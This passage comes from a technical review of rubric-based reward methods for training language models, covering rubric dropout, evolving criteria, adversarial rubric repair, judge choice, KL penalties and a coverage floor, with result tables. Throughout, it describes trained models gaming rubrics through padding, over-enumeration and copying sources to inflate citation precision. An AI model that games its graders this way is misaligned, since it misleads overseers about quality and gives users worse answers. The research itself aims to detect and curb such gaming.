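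The table shows the reference judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600). The middle columns give the gain over no dropout, and the last column gives the further gain from dropping blocks instead of single criteria at the 50% rate.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Further gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
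| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | +6.4 | +7.0 | +1.5 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | +5.3 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | +2.4 | +3.4 | +2.2 |

The medical gains are uncertain. For the 4B medical model, the team ran each kind of dropout twice at the 50% rate. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, so the 3.0-point gain in the table disappeared in the repeat. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, below ordinary dropout in the first run and above it in the second. Every other setting had a single run, and a difference of one to three points could be due to chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

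At a dropout rate of 60%, the 8B medical model scored 0.5 points lower than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Another way to vary the rubric, giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ most, lowered the score by 1.2 points.

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. The 8B medical model's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, the 8B model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

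### Criteria that change during training

Neither ProRubric's grouping nor dropout adds a criterion for a fault the rubric's writers overlooked, although ProRubric's failure clauses can. Developers can add fixed criteria for known faults, which recovered part of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* but very little in Ryu and colleagues' experiment. A general criterion of this kind is easy to write but hard to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's failures on the added criterion for scope and suitability, and judged 52% of them unjustified. More specific criteria are easier to judge, but someone has to foresee the fault and write them for each prompt.

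*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find faults as they appear during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer comes from the model in training and the other from an earlier version. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with points. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that step. One new criterion requires the answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", both typical faults of rubric-trained models.

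Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three tests in the table and on science prompts for GPQA-Diamond. The first three columns are win rates, and all the figures are percentages.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
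| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Rubric and fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Rubric and criteria from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written rubric alone. With length control, the gain was 2.4 points, so much of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers. Fixed general criteria achieved nearly the same length-controlled gain without any comparisons during training. A variant that always compared against the original model had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate, at 31.5. The gain on GPQA-Diamond can't come from length, but it was 1.9 points on a 198-question test, which is only about four more correct answers.

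*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Each prompt starts with permanent criteria that a model wrote after a web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the reports generated for a prompt, along with their search results, and adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric didn't mention, and negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying text word for word from a source to raise citation precision. The method then removes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores differ most.

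Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Basing the permanent criteria on a search also helped. In a shorter experiment with unchanging rubrics, criteria written without a search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while criteria written after a search left it nearly unchanged at 37.9. These gains are modest given that the method needs a strong model to read every group of reports.

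Removing criteria on which every report scores the same also has a drawback. Once every report avoids copying, the criterion against copying is dropped, and the habit could return until GPT-4.1 detects it again. Shan and Shao warn more generally that criteria that change along with the model can drift, create feedback loops and depend too heavily on the evaluator. A developer also can't compare rewards from different points in training if the rubric has changed in between.

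### Improving the rubric before training

The theory in *Chasing the Tail* implies that errors in scoring the top answers do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore build criteria by comparing very good answers. They start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone and a pool of answers from stronger models. In each round, they score the pool, take the two best answers, and ask GPT-4.1 to turn their differences into new or sharper criteria. In one example, about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

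They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several versions of the rubrics and compared its answers to health questions with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. The model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of the comparisons. The win rate was 22.4% after one round of rubric revision using answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 26.5% after one round using answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34.4% after four rounds using answers from a wider range of strong models. The HealthBench score rose from 30.0 with the initial rubrics to 35.1 with the last version. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, but physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

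The improved rubrics still ranked only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers correctly, up from 40.3%, counting ties as failures. Models trained on them kept their gains much longer than those trained on the initial rubrics but eventually declined too. The kind of criteria may partly explain this. Only 6.6% of the changes to the health rubrics introduced penalties or prohibitions, while 16.7% demanded explicit statements or justifications. Even the criterion about imaging gives credit for a mention.

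In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in a rubric by attacking it. In each round, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. Asked for the capital of France, the attacker might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate quality judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

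On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics identified that answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for those built with the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

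Training three small models on 2,000 prompts with these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The benefit was largest for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, while the best competing method reached 42.2%. The experiment didn't track gaming during training, so it shows that the rubrics give better results, but not that they resist gaming for longer. An attacker that writes a few answers per prompt may miss tricks that a model finds over thousands of attempts. If the quality judge is wrong about a fault, the repair can penalise good answers. Each rubric takes many model calls, though the developer makes them only once.

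### Stronger judges, early stopping and a KL penalty

A stronger training judge gives less unearned credit, and the extra cost is affordable for a small run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens, and GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15. A typical run grades 153,600 answers. If each takes 4,000 input tokens, input costs about $1,840 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $92 with GPT-4o-mini. For a run a thousand times larger, the difference would be about $1.75 million.

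The benefit depends on the task. Shao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, write and apply the rubrics in place of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 steps, its average benchmark score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did this and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with weak judges suggest a much larger loss, but Shao and colleagues' run may have been too short for the difference to develop.

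Early stopping works when quality rises before it falls. Stopping the 8B medical model in the Rubric Dropout experiment near step 240 would have kept its peak score of 31.2, whereas dropout averaged 30.1 late in training. But the developer has to find the peak, and grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps up to step 600 takes 30,000 gradings by the expensive judge. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford these checks or has reason to train longer.

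In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the ordinary sum produced no early peak in appropriateness, so there was no early checkpoint worth keeping for it. With ProRubric, the model's appropriateness score was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end. Combining ProRubric with an early checkpoint could work well, although the paper doesn't report how much coverage the model had gained by step 50.

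The table gives the paper's average results for the 4B medical model with KL penalties of different weights.

| Penalty weight | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 26.6 |

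With the ordinary sum, the two weaker penalties removed most of the gain in coverage but almost none of the damage. Only the strongest penalty restored appropriateness, and at that strength the model hardly learned anything. The penalty limits how much the model changes but doesn't make those changes better.

Combining ProRubric with a weight of 0.01 looks more promising. It kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage, brought appropriateness to within about six points of the untrained model's, and cut the average answer from 9,800 to 4,900 characters. However, this is the most attractive of several settings, and the paper says that the part of the comparison to emphasise was chosen after the results were seen. The experiment therefore needs to be repeated with the weight fixed in advance.

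### A floor on coverage

A conciseness ratio lets a writer make up for a missing point by saving words. Developers can also replace it with a rule that an answer must include all the required points before its length counts, and then rank the shortest of the passing answers highest.

In the example of the two medicines, the floor would require the three points about taking them together. These points are 60, 120 and 200 tokens long, and the introduction is 40 tokens long.

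| Answer | Tokens | Tokens per point | Required points | Rank with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short points about each medicine | 115 | 38.3 | 0 of 3 | Fails |
| Two of the points about the combination | 220 | 110.0 | 2 of 3 | Fails |
| All three points about the combination | 420 | 140.0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| All six points | 495 | 82.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 |

The answer with all three required points ranks last under the ratio and first under the floor. The floor also rewards cutting that answer's introduction, which shortens the answer to 380 tokens without removing anything the reader needs. Splitting a fact into several points no longer raises the score, because the list of required points is fixed. A fixed penalty per token would still let a writer gain by dropping a required point that earns less credit than the penalty for its length.

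The floor has to specify which points are required. If it required any four of the six, the shortest passing answer would take 175 tokens and leave out the level of kidney function at which the combination becomes dangerous. Somebody therefore has to decide what a sufficient answer to each question must contain, which is the same work as writing a good rubric.

Once an answer meets the floor, any further content lowers its score. The winning answer omits the common side effect, and would also omit a definition for beginners or a warning that the evidence is weak, unless the list requires them. The length rule also favours the shortest wording that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts "ask about your kidney function" in place of the 200-token explanation, the model will learn to write that instead. The requirement should therefore state the actual threshold, and a strict judge should check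 it.

A floor is harder to use as a training reward than as a way to compare finished systems. If all eight answers in a GRPO group miss the floor, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran into a similar problem when it merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, and about two thirds of the sampled groups received identical rewards. A developer could give partial credit below the floor:

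$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } C < 1 \\ 2 - T/T_{\max} & \text{if } C = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the share of required points that the answer covers, $T$ is its length and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, the answer with two required points earns 0.67, the one with all six points 1.51 and the one with just the three required points 1.58. An answer can never gain by trading a required point for brevity. This formula follows from the aims of the floor, and it would need testing with a model trained on it.

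The same approach works for citations. A developer can require each report to state its main conclusions with adequate support, and compare citation precision only among reports that do. A report that deleted an unsupported main conclusion would then fail instead of improving its percentage.

Some measures are more useful if they stay out of the reward, as the physicians' consensus criteria did. When the paper added its criterion on scope and suitability to ProRubric, appropriateness rose further, from 36.8 to 43.1. But the paper doesn't count this criterion as part of the method, because it overlaps with the physicians' criteria. Including it in the reward may well improve the answers, but it also makes the physicians' criteria a less independent test.

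A measure can be left out of the reward with little loss in performance. Shao and colleagues directly rewarded good citations only for the first 650 steps of their main run. When they continued one run both with and without that reward, performance was about the same.
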